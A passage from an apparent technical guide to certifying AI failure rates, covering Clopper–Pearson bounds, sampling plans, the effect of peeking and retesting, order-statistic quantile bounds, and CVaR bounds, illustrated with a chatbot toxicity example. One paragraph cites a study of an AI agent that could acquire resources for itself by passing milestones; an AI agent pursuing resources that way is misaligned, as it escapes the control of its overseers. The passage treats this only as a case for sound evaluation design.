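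The calculation assumes that the prompts are drawn independently from the cases that matter, which is doubtful for public suites. Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, another of the eight, with 9,089 real user queries. By two measures of text similarity, the benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Observing zero failures on such a suite bounds the failure rate on similar prompts, but not in live traffic unless the evaluator can show a link between the two. The comparison covers only ordinary use. The suites may resemble real attacks more closely, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of attacks to test this against.

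The evaluator also has to decide what one trial is. If an expert sends a model 100 messages and adapts each one to the previous reply, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. A related problem arises in Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reported that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Kaur calculates a two-sided 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. (A two-sided interval splits delta between its two ends, so with zero failures its upper end is about 3.7/n.) But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 were harmful. Users receive individual responses, so they would need an interval for the rate per response, which the published figures don't give.

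For tasks with several steps, what a test with no successful attempts proves also depends on whether the agent loses its progress when it fails. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers an AI agent that could do something dangerous, such as acquiring resources for itself, only by passing four milestones in order. Evaluators start the agent ten times at each milestone, and it fails all 40 times. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, these results show with 97.5% confidence that its chance of completing the whole task is below 1% for up to 169 attempts at individual milestones. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same results cover only 10 attempts. Both figures assume that the agent is no more likely to pass a milestone in deployment than in the test, which the test cannot check.

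### The chance of passing

Testing the minimum number of examples protects the customer from a false certificate, but a good system can still easily fail the test. Suppose the company must show that fewer than 1% of replies fail, and it tests 299 replies with no failures allowed. If the true failure rate is 0.5%, half the limit, the chatbot passes with probability 0.995^299, or 22%. Even at a true rate of 0.1%, it passes only 74% of the time. For an 80% chance of passing, the true rate would have to be about 0.075%, roughly one-thirteenth of the 1% limit.

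A good system is more likely to pass a larger test that allows some failures. Manufacturers have long designed product inspections this way. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve*, from the US standards agency's engineering handbook, describes the method. The designer chooses a failure rate at which a batch should usually pass and a higher one at which it should rarely pass. Setting the binomial probability of passing at each rate gives two equations, which the designer solves for the sample size and the number of failures to allow. deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, proposes the same kind of test for regulating AI systems. A system passes if the Clopper–Pearson bound on its failure rate is at or below the target rate, which is equivalent to setting a maximum number of failures.

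Each plan in the next table certifies a failure rate below 1% with a delta of 5% and allows the most failures its sample size permits. The last column gives the probability that a system with a failure rate of exactly 1% passes.

| Examples | Failures allowed | Passes at 0.1% | Passes at 0.25% | Passes at 0.5% | Passes at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 74% | 47% | 22% | 5.0% |
| 500 | 1 | 91% | 64% | 29% | 4.0% |
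| 1,000 | 4 | 99.6% | 89% | 44% | 2.9% |
| 2,100 | 13 | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 83% | 4.3% |

A developer who expects a true rate of 0.5% and wants at least an 80% chance of passing therefore needs at least 1,941 examples, with 12 failures allowed. That is about 6.5 times the sample needed when no failures are allowed. If the true rate is 0.1%, a plan with only 473 examples and one allowed failure gives a 92% chance of passing.

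The sample has to grow because the test must distinguish a failure rate of 0.5% from one of 1%. In 299 examples, these rates produce 1.5 and 3 failures on average, a difference that chance easily explains. In 2,100 examples, they produce 10.5 and 21, which are easier to tell apart.

The developer doesn't know the true rate when planning the test and has to guess it from a pilot or an earlier version. A wrong guess changes the chance of passing but doesn't invalidate the certificate, because delta limits the probability of a false pass regardless of the guess.

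### Why the allowance comes first

The sample size, delta and the target rate determine how many failures are allowed, so fixing these three before the test also fixes the allowance. An evaluator who has fixed the sample size and delta can also validly report the Clopper–Pearson bound for however many failures occur. A company that finds 10 failures in 1,000 may certify a rate below 1.69%, but it may not change the rules afterward so that the system passes at 1%.

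Suppose a company finds 5 failures in 1,000 examples. At a delta of 5%, the bound is 1.05%, just above the 1% target. At a delta of 10%, the bound is 0.93%, so the system would pass. If the company switches to 10% only when it needs to, it allows up to 5 failures while claiming 95% confidence, which requires 4 or fewer. A system with a true failure rate of 1% would then pass 6.6% of the time instead of 2.9%, exceeding the promised limit of 5%.

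Extending the test after a failure weakens the guarantee more. Suppose the company plans to pass the system if 299 replies contain no failures, but it finds one. It tests another 174 replies, since one failure in 473 would also be enough to pass. If a second failure appears, it continues to 628, where two are allowed. Each plan on its own has at most a 5% chance of passing a system whose true failure rate is 1%. The chance that such a system passes at one of the three stages is 9.3%, and every further extension raises it. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) calls the general practice peeking, and notes that someone who stops only when an ordinary test gives the desired result will eventually get it.

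*Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) measured how peeking at results affects rankings of AI models. In simulations with six equally good models, standard methods with a nominal error rate of 5% wrongly ranked some model above another in 30% to 51% of runs when the evaluator checked the results 200 times. With a single planned check, the error rate was below 4%. A test designed for repeated checking erred in 1.6% of runs. Evaluators who want to be able to stop early should use such a test from the start, though it needs a somewhat larger sample.

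Repeating a failed test on fresh examples has the same effect as extending it. A system with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing the 299-example test on each attempt, so it has a better than even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts. deVadoss describes such retesting as the usual practice when a developer withdraws an AI system and later has it certified again. One remedy is to halve the permitted error with each test, starting at 2.5%, so that the total never exceeds 5%. The first test then needs 368 clean examples and each later test needs about 69 more than the last, so a good system becomes less likely to pass with each test. deVadoss also considers a scheme that restores part of the error allowance after each pass. This keeps certification achievable, but it limits only the proportion of certificates that are false, not the chance of ever issuing a false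 one.

Testers must also define a failure before the test. Many systems have an adjustable cutoff, such as the score above which a filter blocks a reply, and *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) warns that choosing the cutoff after the test can make a system look more reliable than it is. Uddin and his co-authors' routing method has a similar weakness. It tries one cutoff after another on the same calibration data and accepts the first whose Clopper–Pearson bound meets the target. They argue that this needs no correction because the order of the cutoffs is fixed. But the statistical result they rely on requires the search to stop at the first cutoff that fails, and their procedure continues until one passes.

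Uddin and colleagues set delta, the allowed probability that the bound fails, to 10%, but the measured failure rate exceeded a 10% target in 7 of 34 cases (21%) and a 5% target in 36% of cases. They attribute this to small samples and borderline cases. Noise in the test sets may explain part of it, and so may counting only cases in which the method found an acceptable cutoff. The search over cutoffs probably contributed too, because a small sample alone should not make a Clopper–Pearson bound fail more often than delta allows.

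## Choosing n so that the quantile bound is tight enough to use

At the minimum sample size, the largest loss is the only order statistic that gives a valid bound, and it varies a great deal from one calibration set to the next. Pál and Makai (2013), in *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis*, simulated the 59-run rule from reactor safety 1,000 times. Each time, they drew 59 values from a lognormal distribution, which has a long upper tail, and took the largest as the bound. The distribution's true 95% quantile is about 28, but the bounds ranged from 22 to 132.

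Pál and Makai object above all that a repeat of the analysis has an even chance of giving a higher bound than the first. The same is true of any bound computed from fresh data, however precise, so the width of the range is the better objection. Hessling (2016), in *Sampling Variance and Bias of the Wilks Conservative Estimate of Confidence Intervals*, also criticizes the spread and puts the relative sampling uncertainty of such bounds at up to 100%. (Hessling gives a failure rate of up to 10% instead of 5% as well, but under a different definition of failure. The probability that the largest of 59 values lies below the 95% quantile is 4.8%.)

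Extra examples tighten the bound by letting an evaluator report a lower-ranked loss with the same confidence. They don't help if the evaluator keeps reporting the largest loss, because the largest of 1,000 losses tends to be higher than the largest of 299.

### Which loss to report

Let q be the true beta quantile again. The k-th smallest loss, X(k), is too low only if at least k of the n losses lie below q, which leaves at most n - k losses at or above it. Each loss has a probability of at least tau of being at or above q. The chance that X(k) is too low is therefore no greater than the chance that a binomial count, with n trials and probability tau, comes out at n - k or less. The evaluator reports X(k) for the smallest k that satisfies

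P( Binomial(n, tau) ≤ n - k ) ≤ delta

The number of exceedances allowed is n - k. With none allowed, the condition reduces to beta^n ≤ delta, which determines the minimum sample size. The rank k depends only on n, beta and delta, so the evaluator can calculate it before seeing any losses. OpenTURNS gives the rule in a form that can be used in a spreadsheet: k = 1 + BINOM.INV(n, beta, 1 - delta). For 1,000 examples at the 99% level and a delta of 5%, k is 996. For 200 examples, the formula returns 201, a rank that doesn't exist, so there is no bound.

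*Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) derives the same rank for calibrating AI predictors. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) also bounds a loss quantile with a sample quantile at an adjusted level, and uses wireless network delays as an example.

The next table gives the smallest n for each number of exceedances, with delta at 5%. The average level, k/(n + 1), is the share of future cases that the bound covers, averaged over calibration sets.

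| Exceedances allowed | n for the 95% quantile | Average level | n for the 99% quantile | Average level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 98.3% | 299 | 99.67% |
| 1 | 93 | 97.9% | 473 | 99.58% |
| 2 | 124 | 97.6% | 628 | 99.52% |
| 3 | 153 | 97.4% | 773 | 99.48% |
| 4 | 181 | 97.3% | 913 | 99.45% |
| 5 | 208 | 97.1% | 1,049 | 99.43% |
| 9 | 311 | 96.8% | 1,568 | 99.36% |

These sample sizes match those of a pass/fail test that allows the same number of failures. At the 99% level, allowing the first exceedance adds 174 examples to the required sample size, and allowing the ninth adds 127. The increase per exceedance keeps falling towards 100, the number of examples that contain one tail case on average.

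With 1,000 scored replies, the chatbot company can allow four exceedances and report its fifth-highest toxicity score. Allowing a fifth exceedance would raise the chance of a false bound above the permitted 5%. Since 913 replies would have been enough to allow four, the other 87 raise the confidence from 95% to 97.1% but don't tighten the bound. If the company can afford 49 more ratings, for a total of 1,049, it can report the sixth-highest score. It has to decide whether to add them before looking at the scores.

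Taking a lower-ranked value from a larger sample can make the bound much tighter. In Pál and Makai's simulated distribution, 90% of bounds based on the largest of 59 runs lie between about 28 and 58, while 90% of those based on the fifth-largest of 181 runs lie between 28 and 38. Using a lower rank also makes a vacuous bound less likely. When one reply in 1,000 scores the maximum of 1, about a quarter of calibration sets with 299 replies give a vacuous bound. With 1,000 replies, only about 0.4% do, because at least five replies must score 1 for the bound to be vacuous.

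An evaluator who can't collect more data can choose a lower rank by accepting a lower tail level. *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (Blatman, Delage and colleagues, 2017) uses only 21 measurements of radioactive caesium on waste from nuclear sites. The largest was 156.67 becquerels per square centimetre and the second-largest was 79.67. At 95% confidence, the largest bounds the 86.7% quantile and the second-largest bounds the 79.3% quantile. Lowering the tail level by about seven percentage points therefore roughly halves the bound. Here too, the evaluator must choose the level before seeing the data.

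### How far the bound overshoots

A bound that must be high enough in 95% of calibration sets will be higher than necessary in most of them. On average, the company's fifth-highest score covers 996/1,001 of future replies, so about 0.5% score above it, although the certificate allows up to 1%.

The proportion of the permitted tail that the bound actually leaves uncovered depends almost entirely on the tail count. At a tail count of 10, it averages about one half, whether the evaluator has 200 examples for the 95% quantile, 1,000 for the 99% quantile or 10,000 for the 99.9% quantile. For a delta of 5% and tail counts of 10 or more, a good approximation is

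uncovered share / tau ≈ 1 - 1.645/√(tail count)

Quadrupling the number of examples halves the overshoot in level. With a certified limit of 1%, an average uncovered share of 0.9% requires a tail count of about 270, or about 27,000 examples.

However, a customer cares about the size of the loss, and the tail's shape determines how much larger the loss is at the 99.5% level than at the 99% level. Suppose losses follow an exponential distribution, in which each fixed increase in the loss cuts the share of worse cases by the same factor. The 99% quantile is then ln(100), or 4.61, times the mean loss, and the 99.5% quantile is 15% higher, at ln(200), or 5.30, times the mean.

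Some losses, such as the dollar cost of an agent's mistakes, have a heavier tail. If the share of losses above x falls in proportion to 1/x², halving that share multiplies the loss by the square root of 2, so the 99.5% quantile is 41% above the 99% quantile. If the share falls in proportion to 1/x, the 99.5% quantile is double the 99% quantile. The number of examples and the rank are the same for all three tails.

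The table below covers the 99% quantile for increasing values of n, with delta fixed at 5%. The last two columns show how far the loss at the average level is above the true 99% quantile.

| n | Tail count | Exceedances allowed | Average level | Excess loss, exponential | Excess loss, 1/x² tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 3 | 0 | 99.67% | 24% | 73% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 4 | 99.50% | 15% | 41% |
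| 3,000 | 30 | 20 | 99.30% | 8% | 20% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 83 | 99.16% | 4% | 9% |

The average bound is slightly higher than these figures because a few calibration sets produce very high bounds. With 1,000 examples, the bound averages 17% above the true quantile for exponential losses and 53% above it for losses with a 1/x² tail.

The spread of the bound matters as much as its average, since a company gets only one calibration set. For exponential losses, 90% of bounds from 299 examples lie between 1.0 and 1.9 times the true quantile. The top of this range falls to 1.35 times with 1,000 examples and 1.08 times with 10,000. For the 1/x² tail, the top of the range is 7.6 times the true quantile with 299 examples, 2.3 times with 1,000 and 1.2 times with 10,000. Someone with heavy-tailed losses who uses the minimum sample size could easily report a bound several times too high.

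The bound overshoots less when the tail is lighter than exponential. For the 99% quantile of a normal distribution, Hallee and Metzroth calculated an average overshoot of 24% with 299 runs, 17% with 473 and 11% with 913. These percentages assume a mean of zero and would change if every loss rose by a constant. In standard deviations, the overshoot falls from 0.55 with 299 runs to 0.25 with 913. For their own safety analyses, which use the 95% quantile, they recommended 153 runs instead of 59, which cuts the average overshoot from 41% to 21%. They judged that further runs would bring diminishing returns.

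Nobody knows the shape of the tail in advance, but the evaluator can roughly estimate how much the overshoot raises the bound by comparing the bound with the ordinary sample quantile of the calibration losses. For the chatbot, they would compare the fifth-highest score with the eleventh-highest. A table in OpenTURNS's *Estimating a quantile by Wilks' method* gives both ranks for the 95% quantile. With 59 examples, the bound is the 59th smallest value and the sample quantile is the 57th. With 991 examples, the ranks are 953 and 942, so the gap shrinks from about 3.4% of the sample to 1.1%.

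Suppose the customer will accept a 99% quantile of at most 0.40. If the company's fifth-highest score is 0.55 and its eleventh-highest is 0.25, a larger calibration set might well bring the bound below the limit. If the eleventh-highest is already 0.50, more ratings will probably confirm that the chatbot is not good enough. The sample quantile is uncertain at a tail count of 10, so this comparison helps in planning the next calibration set but is not part of the guarantee. The company must also calculate the new bound from fresh examples only, or plan in advance for a second look at the data.

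### Why the DKW inequality needs so many more examples

Under the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, the observed share of losses at or below a given value has the same margin of error for every value. With 1,000 examples and a delta of 5%, this margin is 3.9 percentage points.

A uniform margin has to be wide enough for the middle of the distribution, where sampling error is greatest. The standard error of an observed share is √(p(1 - p)/n), where p is the true share. With 1,000 examples, it is 1.6 percentage points at the median but only 0.3 at the 99% quantile. The inequality applies the same 3.9-point margin to both. Since 99% plus 3.9 points is more than 100%, the inequality gives no bound on the 99% quantile.

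The inequality gives a bound on the quantile only once its margin shrinks to tau. The margin shrinks with the square root of n, so the required n grows with the square of 1/tau. The 99% quantile therefore takes 14,979 examples, compared with 299 under the binomial rule, and the 99.9% quantile takes about 1.5 million, compared with 2,995. Even with 14,979 examples, only the largest loss can serve as the inequality's bound on the 99% quantile, whereas the binomial rule allows a bound that 129 of the losses exceed.

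The inequality also gives a looser bound when both methods work. With 1,000 examples, it bounds the 95% quantile by the 989th smallest loss, while the binomial rule uses the 962nd. On average, the 989th smallest loss covers 98.8% of future cases and the 962nd covers 96.1%.

The required n grows quadratically in 1/tau because the bound uses the same margin everywhere. Bartl and Mendelson (2023), in *On a variance dependent Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality*, prove a version whose margin narrows towards both ends of the distribution, where sampling error is smaller. For a fixed delta, their result implies that a uniform bound can reach a tail mass of tau with n roughly proportional to 1/tau, apart from a factor that grows extremely slowly. But they leave two constants unspecified, so an evaluator can't use the result to calculate n.

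### Four quantile bounds on the same images

Snell and colleagues' 2022 image-labelling experiment shows how large these differences are in practice. Their model marked which of 80 kinds of object appeared in each MS-COCO photograph. The loss combined the share of objects the model missed with the share of absent objects it wrongly reported. In each of 1,000 trials, they split 2,000 images at random into 500 for calibration and 1,500 for testing, and bounded the 90% quantile of the loss with a delta of 5%. Each method also chose the model's decision threshold from 500 candidates, which meant dividing delta by 500.

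| Method | Guaranteed 90% quantile | Actual 90% quantile |
|---|---|---|
| Single order statistic | 0.166 | 0.132 |
| Berk–Jones | 0.179 | 0.134 |
| DKW inequality | 0.287 | 0.150 |
| Bound designed for the mean | 0.968 | 0.154 |

The actual values differ slightly because the methods give different thresholds. The slack is 0.034 for the order statistic and 0.137 for the DKW inequality, about four times as much. With delta divided among 500 thresholds, the binomial rule puts the threshold at about the 474th of the 500 losses, and the DKW inequality puts it at the 498th, close to the worst. For a single threshold fixed in advance, the ranks would be 462 for the binomial rule and 478 for the DKW inequality.

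Like the DKW inequality, the Berk–Jones method bounds every quantile at once, but its margins follow the Beta distribution of each order statistic, so they narrow in the tail. In this experiment, bounding all the quantiles added only 0.013 to the bound on the 90% quantile.

The bound designed for the mean is loose because the mean only weakly constrains a quantile. This method guaranteed a mean loss of at most 0.097, so by Markov's inequality no more than 10% of losses can be 0.97 or higher, or the mean would be larger. The inequality assumes the worst case, in which 90% of images have a loss of zero and the rest have a loss of 0.97. The actual mean loss was 0.048, so even with unlimited data the bound would only fall to 0.48, more than three times the actual quantile.

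Bounds that add the standard deviation have a similar weakness. Blatman and colleagues used three inequalities based on the mean and standard deviation to bound the share of their waste that exceeded 100 becquerels per square centimetre. With resampling to allow for uncertainty in both statistics, they obtained upper limits of 23.3%, 26.5% and 44.8% at 95% confidence. The two lower figures also require assumptions about the shape of the distribution. Only one of the 21 measurements exceeded 100, so the Clopper–Pearson bound is 20.7%, which is lower than all three limits and needs no assumption about shape. They considered order statistics unusable here because 100 was not one of the measured values, but the Clopper–Pearson bound requires only the number of measurements above 100 and the total.

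### When one quantile is not enough

A single order statistic gives the tightest of these bounds when the evaluator has fixed one tail level in advance, but not when the target is a range of quantiles. Snell and colleagues argue for methods that cover many quantiles because a regulator or customer may later ask for a different measure. Their bound on the average of the quantiles from 85% to 95% was 0.182 with a version of Berk–Jones restricted to that range, 0.189 with order statistics at ten levels and delta divided among them, and 0.744 with the DKW inequality. Every method gave a looser bound on CVaR.

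A company that needs only a few levels can divide delta among them, which loosens each bound only slightly. To certify three quantiles together, the chatbot company can allow each a delta of 1.67%. For the 99% quantile, this reduces the permitted exceedances from four to three, so the company reports its fourth-highest score instead of its fifth-highest.

Methods that cover a whole range of quantiles can still be very conservative in small samples. Shi and colleagues used 200 images to tune a model so that the average of its 85% to 95% loss quantiles would stay below 0.4 with 90% confidence. With Berk–Jones, the test result was 0.31 below the limit on average and never exceeded it. Their own method, which tracks how future losses could fall among the sorted calibration losses, came within 0.07 of the limit on average and met it in 90.4% of trials. Part of the improvement probably comes from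 bounding only the average, whereas Berk–Jones bounds every quantile in the range.

Other methods can give tighter bounds, but without the exact guarantee. In simulations, Pourmohamad, Richardson and Sansó (2026), in *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals*, often obtained shorter intervals than the classical order-statistic method. They tune their method by resampling the data and treating the sample's quantiles as the true ones, so its confidence level is only approximate. The approximation is least reliable when few examples fall in the tail, because the sample quantiles are then poor estimates.

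## How loose CVaR bounds are and how the looseness scales

Unlike a quantile bound, a CVaR bound has to cover how bad the worst replies are, including any that the calibration set missed. The data don't limit how bad the missed replies can be, so a distribution-free method must allow for losses up to the maximum, B. CVaR bounds are therefore much looser than quantile bounds, even with perfect calibration results.

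### The bound when every loss is zero

The company's best possible result is 1,000 replies that all score 0. The sample CVaR is then 0 at every tail level, but the bound must still be above 0, because the chatbot might produce bad replies so rarely that none appeared in the sample.

Consider a chatbot whose loss is B on a small share p of replies and 0 on the rest. If p is at most tau, the worst share tau of replies contains all the bad replies and some zeros, so

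CVaR = pB/tau

For example, if one reply in 1,000 is as toxic as possible, those replies make up a tenth of the worst 1%, and the 99% CVaR is 0.1B. *The Privacy Price of Tail-Risk Learning* (Mansouri, 2026) derives the same result from the minimum formula for CVaR.

This chatbot produces n zeros in a row with probability (1 - p)^n, which is above delta for every p below 1 - delta^(1/n), the upper limit on the failure rate after a clean sheet. If a method reported a lower CVaR than such a chatbot has, it would be wrong too often. After n zeros, a valid bound therefore cannot be lower than

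B × (1 - delta^(1/n)) / tau, or about 3B/(n × tau) at 95% confidence

The company can safely report exactly this value. For a given share of non-zero losses, CVaR is highest when all of them equal B. So if the true CVaR were above the reported value, the share of non-zero losses would have to exceed 1 - delta^(1/n), and the probability of drawing n zeros would be below delta.

The table gives this floor as a multiple of B, with delta at 5%.

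| Calibration examples (n) | 90% CVaR | 95% CVaR | 99% CVaR | 99.9% CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.149 | 0.297 | vacuous | vacuous |
| 500 | 0.060 | 0.119 | 0.597 | vacuous |
| 1,000 | 0.030 | 0.060 | 0.299 | vacuous |
| 10,000 | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.030 | 0.300 |

With 1,000 perfect replies, the company can certify that the 99% quantile is 0, but only that the 99% CVaR is at most 0.30. With 299 perfect replies, the fewest that can certify the quantile, the CVaR bound is 0.997, which is almost vacuous. An evaluator can estimate how many examples a lower CVaR bound requires by dividing the minimum for the quantile by the slack they will accept, as a fraction of B. At the 99% level, a slack of 0.05B takes about 6,000 examples, and a slack of 0.01B takes about 30,000.

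*Resolution-Aware Experimental Design under Partial Identifiability* (Fotias, 2026) proves the same limit for choosing scientific experiments that can distinguish between competing explanations. The loss is the chance that the analysis wrongly rules out the true explanation, and it depends on conditions the scientist can't observe, such as the geology around a well. When every sampled loss is zero, certifying a CVaR of at most a takes a number of examples proportional to ln(1/delta)/(a × tau). Because of this requirement, Fotias used the two benchmark problems with computationally demanding simulations only to compare experiments, and sought CVaR certificates in the other two.

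The maximum loss B must be finite because a failure with probability p can be too rare to appear in the sample and still add pB/tau to the CVaR, an amount that has no limit if B has none. For losses without a maximum, *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes a known limit on the average of the loss raised to a power between 1 and 2.

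The CVaR bound depends on B even if no observed loss comes near it. Suppose an AI agent makes no costly mistakes in 1,000 tasks, and a contract caps the cost of a mistake at $10,000. The 99% CVaR bound is then about $3,000. With a cap of $1 million, the same results give a bound of about $300,000.

Most calibration sets contain some non-zero losses, so unseen failures add to a tail that is already bad. Suppose the worst 1% of the company's 1,000 replies score 0.40 on average. The data can't rule out that another 0.3% of replies score 1. Those replies would fill 30% of the tail, and the rest would still average at least 0.40, so the CVaR could be 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.58. A valid bound usually can't be much lower than this, whatever method is used.

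### Two general bounds

For losses that are not all zero, one well-known bound comes from David Brown's *Large deviations bounds for estimating conditional value-at-risk* (2007). It adds a fixed amount of slack to the sample CVaR:

slack = B × √( 5 ln(3/delta) / (n × tau) )

At a delta of 5%, the margin added to the sample CVaR is 4.5B divided by the square root of the tail count, where B is the maximum possible loss. Even if the sample CVaR is 0, the bound is vacuous (no lower than B) until the tail count reaches about 20.5, which takes 205 examples at the 90% level and 2,048 at the 99% level.

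Brown's bound assumes that the loss is continuous, which excludes pass/fail grades and rounded scores. An evaluator can still use the bound by adding a tiny random amount to every loss. The altered losses are continuous and never lower than the originals, so a bound on their CVaR also bounds the original CVaR.

Thomas and Learned-Miller (2019), in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk*, use the DKW inequality instead. Their calculation amounts to moving a share of cases equal to the inequality's uniform margin from the lowest losses to B, then computing the CVaR of the result. With probability at least 1 - delta, the altered distribution is at least as bad as the true one at every quantile, so its CVaR is at least as high. *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) derives the bound in this form as a special case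 of a more general theorem.

With 1,000 examples and a delta of 5%, the DKW margin is 3.9 percentage points. At the 90% level, the tail is 10 percentage points wide, so the bound assigns the maximum loss to 39% of the tail and the worst observed losses to the rest. At the 99% level, the tail is only one percentage point wide, so the bound assigns the maximum loss to all of it and is vacuous. It stays vacuous until the margin is narrower than the tail, which takes 14,979 examples, the same number as for the DKW bound on the 99% quantile.

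The next table compares the slack in both bounds with the floor when every loss is zero, again as a multiple of B and with delta at 5%. The figures for Thomas and Learned-Miller's bound are its maximum slack. Its slack is smaller when even the mildest tail losses are well above zero.

| n | Floor, 90% | Thomas and Learned-Miller, 90% | Brown, 90% | Floor, 99% | Thomas and Learned-Miller, 99% | Brown, 99% |
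|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.149 | 0.865 | vacuous | vacuous | vacuous | vacuous |
| 500 | 0.060 | 0.547 | 0.640 | 0.597 | vacuous | vacuous |
| 1,000 | 0.030 | 0.387 | 0.452 | 0.299 | vacuous | vacuous |
| 10,000 | 0.003 | 0.122 | 0.143 | 0.030 | vacuous | 0.452 |
| 100,000 | 0.0003 | 0.039 | 0.045 | 0.003 | 0.387 | 0.143 |

Thomas and Learned-Miller's bound is tighter than Brown's at the 90% level but looser at the 99% level. Its slack grows in proportion to 1/tau, while Brown's grows only with the square root of 1/tau. At a delta of 5%, the two have equal slack when tau is about 7%, whatever the sample size. In their own tests, Thomas and Learned-Miller found their upper bound significantly tighter than Brown's in most cases.

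When every loss is zero, reducing the slack to 0.05B at the 99% level takes about 820,000 examples with Brown's bound and about 6 million with Thomas and Learned-Miller's, compared with 6,000 for the floor.

The upper bound in the 2019 paper does not depend on the minimum loss. The paper mistakenly says the maximum loss, which Thomas (2020) corrects in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata*. The bound holds only for a delta of at most 50%.

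### Why a clean tail needs less data than a bad one

The floor is inversely proportional to the tail count, but Brown's slack is inversely proportional only to the square root of that count. Part of the difference arises because Brown's proof is not tight, and part is unavoidable when the tail contains many bad losses.

Mansouri studies CVaR under differential privacy, which requires that no single person's record noticeably affect the result, and also establishes how accurately CVaR can be estimated without that requirement. For the hardest distributions, the average error of the best possible estimate is proportional to B/√(n × tau), and the ordinary sample CVaR achieves this rate. The proof shows that no method can reliably distinguish two systems that fail at slightly different rates, each with about half of its tail at the maximum loss.

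Suppose 0.5% of the chatbot's replies get the maximum score and the rest score 0, so the true 99% CVaR is 0.50. In 1,000 replies, the company expects five bad ones, with a standard deviation of about 2.2. Each bad reply adds 0.1 to the sample CVaR, so the estimate typically misses by about 0.22. In 10,000 replies, it expects 50 bad ones, with a standard deviation of about 7, and each adds 0.01. The typical error falls to 0.07, so ten times the data cuts the error to about a third.

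If the chatbot almost never produces a bad reply, the count varies much less. A sample that would contain 0.1 bad replies on average usually contains none, and seeing none rules out any rate that would give more than three on average. The bound on the number of bad replies then stays near three as n grows, while each one contributes to the CVaR in proportion to 1/n. Halving the slack therefore takes twice the data, compared with four times for a bad tail.

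A bound from Mhammedi, Guedj and Williamson (2020), in *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk*, covers both situations. Write C for the true CVaR as a share of B, and L for ln(2/delta)/(n × tau). With probability at least 1 - delta, the true CVaR exceeds the sample CVaR by no more than B times

max( √(2.4 × C × L), 3L ) + C × ( √(L/2) + L/3 )

The terms with a square root dominate when C is large, and they shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the tail count, as in Mansouri's hard case. As C approaches zero, only 3L is left, and it shrinks in inverse proportion to the tail count itself. Mhammedi and colleagues point out that their bound has the CVaR under the square root, while earlier bounds have the full range of the loss there. Since C is unknown, an evaluator has to solve the inequality for the largest C consistent with the sample.

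Pass/fail losses show how loose these general bounds are. When the failure rate is at most tau, the CVaR is the failure rate times B/tau, so dividing the Clopper–Pearson bound on the failure rate by tau gives a CVaR bound in multiples of B. The table below compares this bound with the one obtained by solving Mhammedi and colleagues' inequality for the same data, using 10,000 examples at the 99% level and a delta of 5%. All values are multiples of B.

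| Failures | Sample CVaR | Clopper–Pearson | Mhammedi and colleagues | Brown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

Thomas and Learned-Miller's bound is vacuous in all three cases. Mhammedi and colleagues' bound has the right rate for a clean tail but is about four times the floor, because their proof uses loose constants. For pass/fail losses, there is no reason to use any bound other than Clopper–Pearson.

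The slack in the Clopper–Pearson column rises from 0.03 with no failures to 0.13 with 50. Reducing it to 0.05 takes 6,000 examples if there are no failures, but about 60,000 if half of the tail fails. An evaluator can choose a number between these based on how bad the tail looked in a pilot.

### Fixing the cutoff in advance

Graded losses usually allow a tighter bound than pass/fail losses, because a reply that scores 0.45 raises the average less than one that scores 1. To benefit from this, the evaluator can turn the CVaR into an ordinary average, for which much better inequalities exist.

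The minimum formula for CVaR says that eta + (1/tau) × E(X - eta)+ equals the CVaR at the best cutoff eta. At any other cutoff, the expression is higher, so it is still a valid upper bound. Fotias uses this in four steps, which carry over directly to the chatbot:

1. Choose the cutoff from separate data, such as a pilot sample, and fix it before looking at the calibration losses.
2. For each calibration loss, record the excess over the cutoff, or zero if there is none.
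3. Compute an upper confidence bound on the mean excess.
4. Divide this bound by tau and add the cutoff.

For the third step, Fotias uses an inequality for averages of bounded variables that gives a much smaller margin when the average is near zero. When the cutoff is 0 and all n losses are zero, the margin is exactly 1 - delta^(1/n), so the CVaR bound equals the floor.

Suppose the cutoff chosen from the pilot for the 99% CVaR is 0.20. Of the company's 1,000 calibration replies, ten exceed the cutoff, by 0.20 on average. The mean excess over all the replies is 0.002, so the sample value of the formula is 0.20 + 0.002/0.01 = 0.40. At 95% confidence, the inequality gives an upper bound of 0.0068 on the true mean excess, so the CVaR bound is 0.20 + 0.0068/0.01 = 0.88.

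That bound is probably too high to interest a customer, but Brown's bound and Thomas and Learned-Miller's are vacuous here. A bound based only on the number of replies above 0.20 is also vacuous, because observing ten in 1,000 isn't enough to show that the true share is below 1%. With 10,000 replies and the same proportions, the fixed-cutoff bound falls to 0.51, while Brown's is 0.85.

The cutoff doesn't have to be very accurate. If 1.5% of replies exceed it instead of 1%, raising it by 0.01 would lower the formula's value by at most 0.005. A small pilot or the results from an earlier version are therefore often good enough for choosing the cutoff, and a bad guess makes the bound looser but not invalid.

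The guarantee does depend on fixing the cutoff in advance, unless the company tries only a few cutoffs and divides delta among them.

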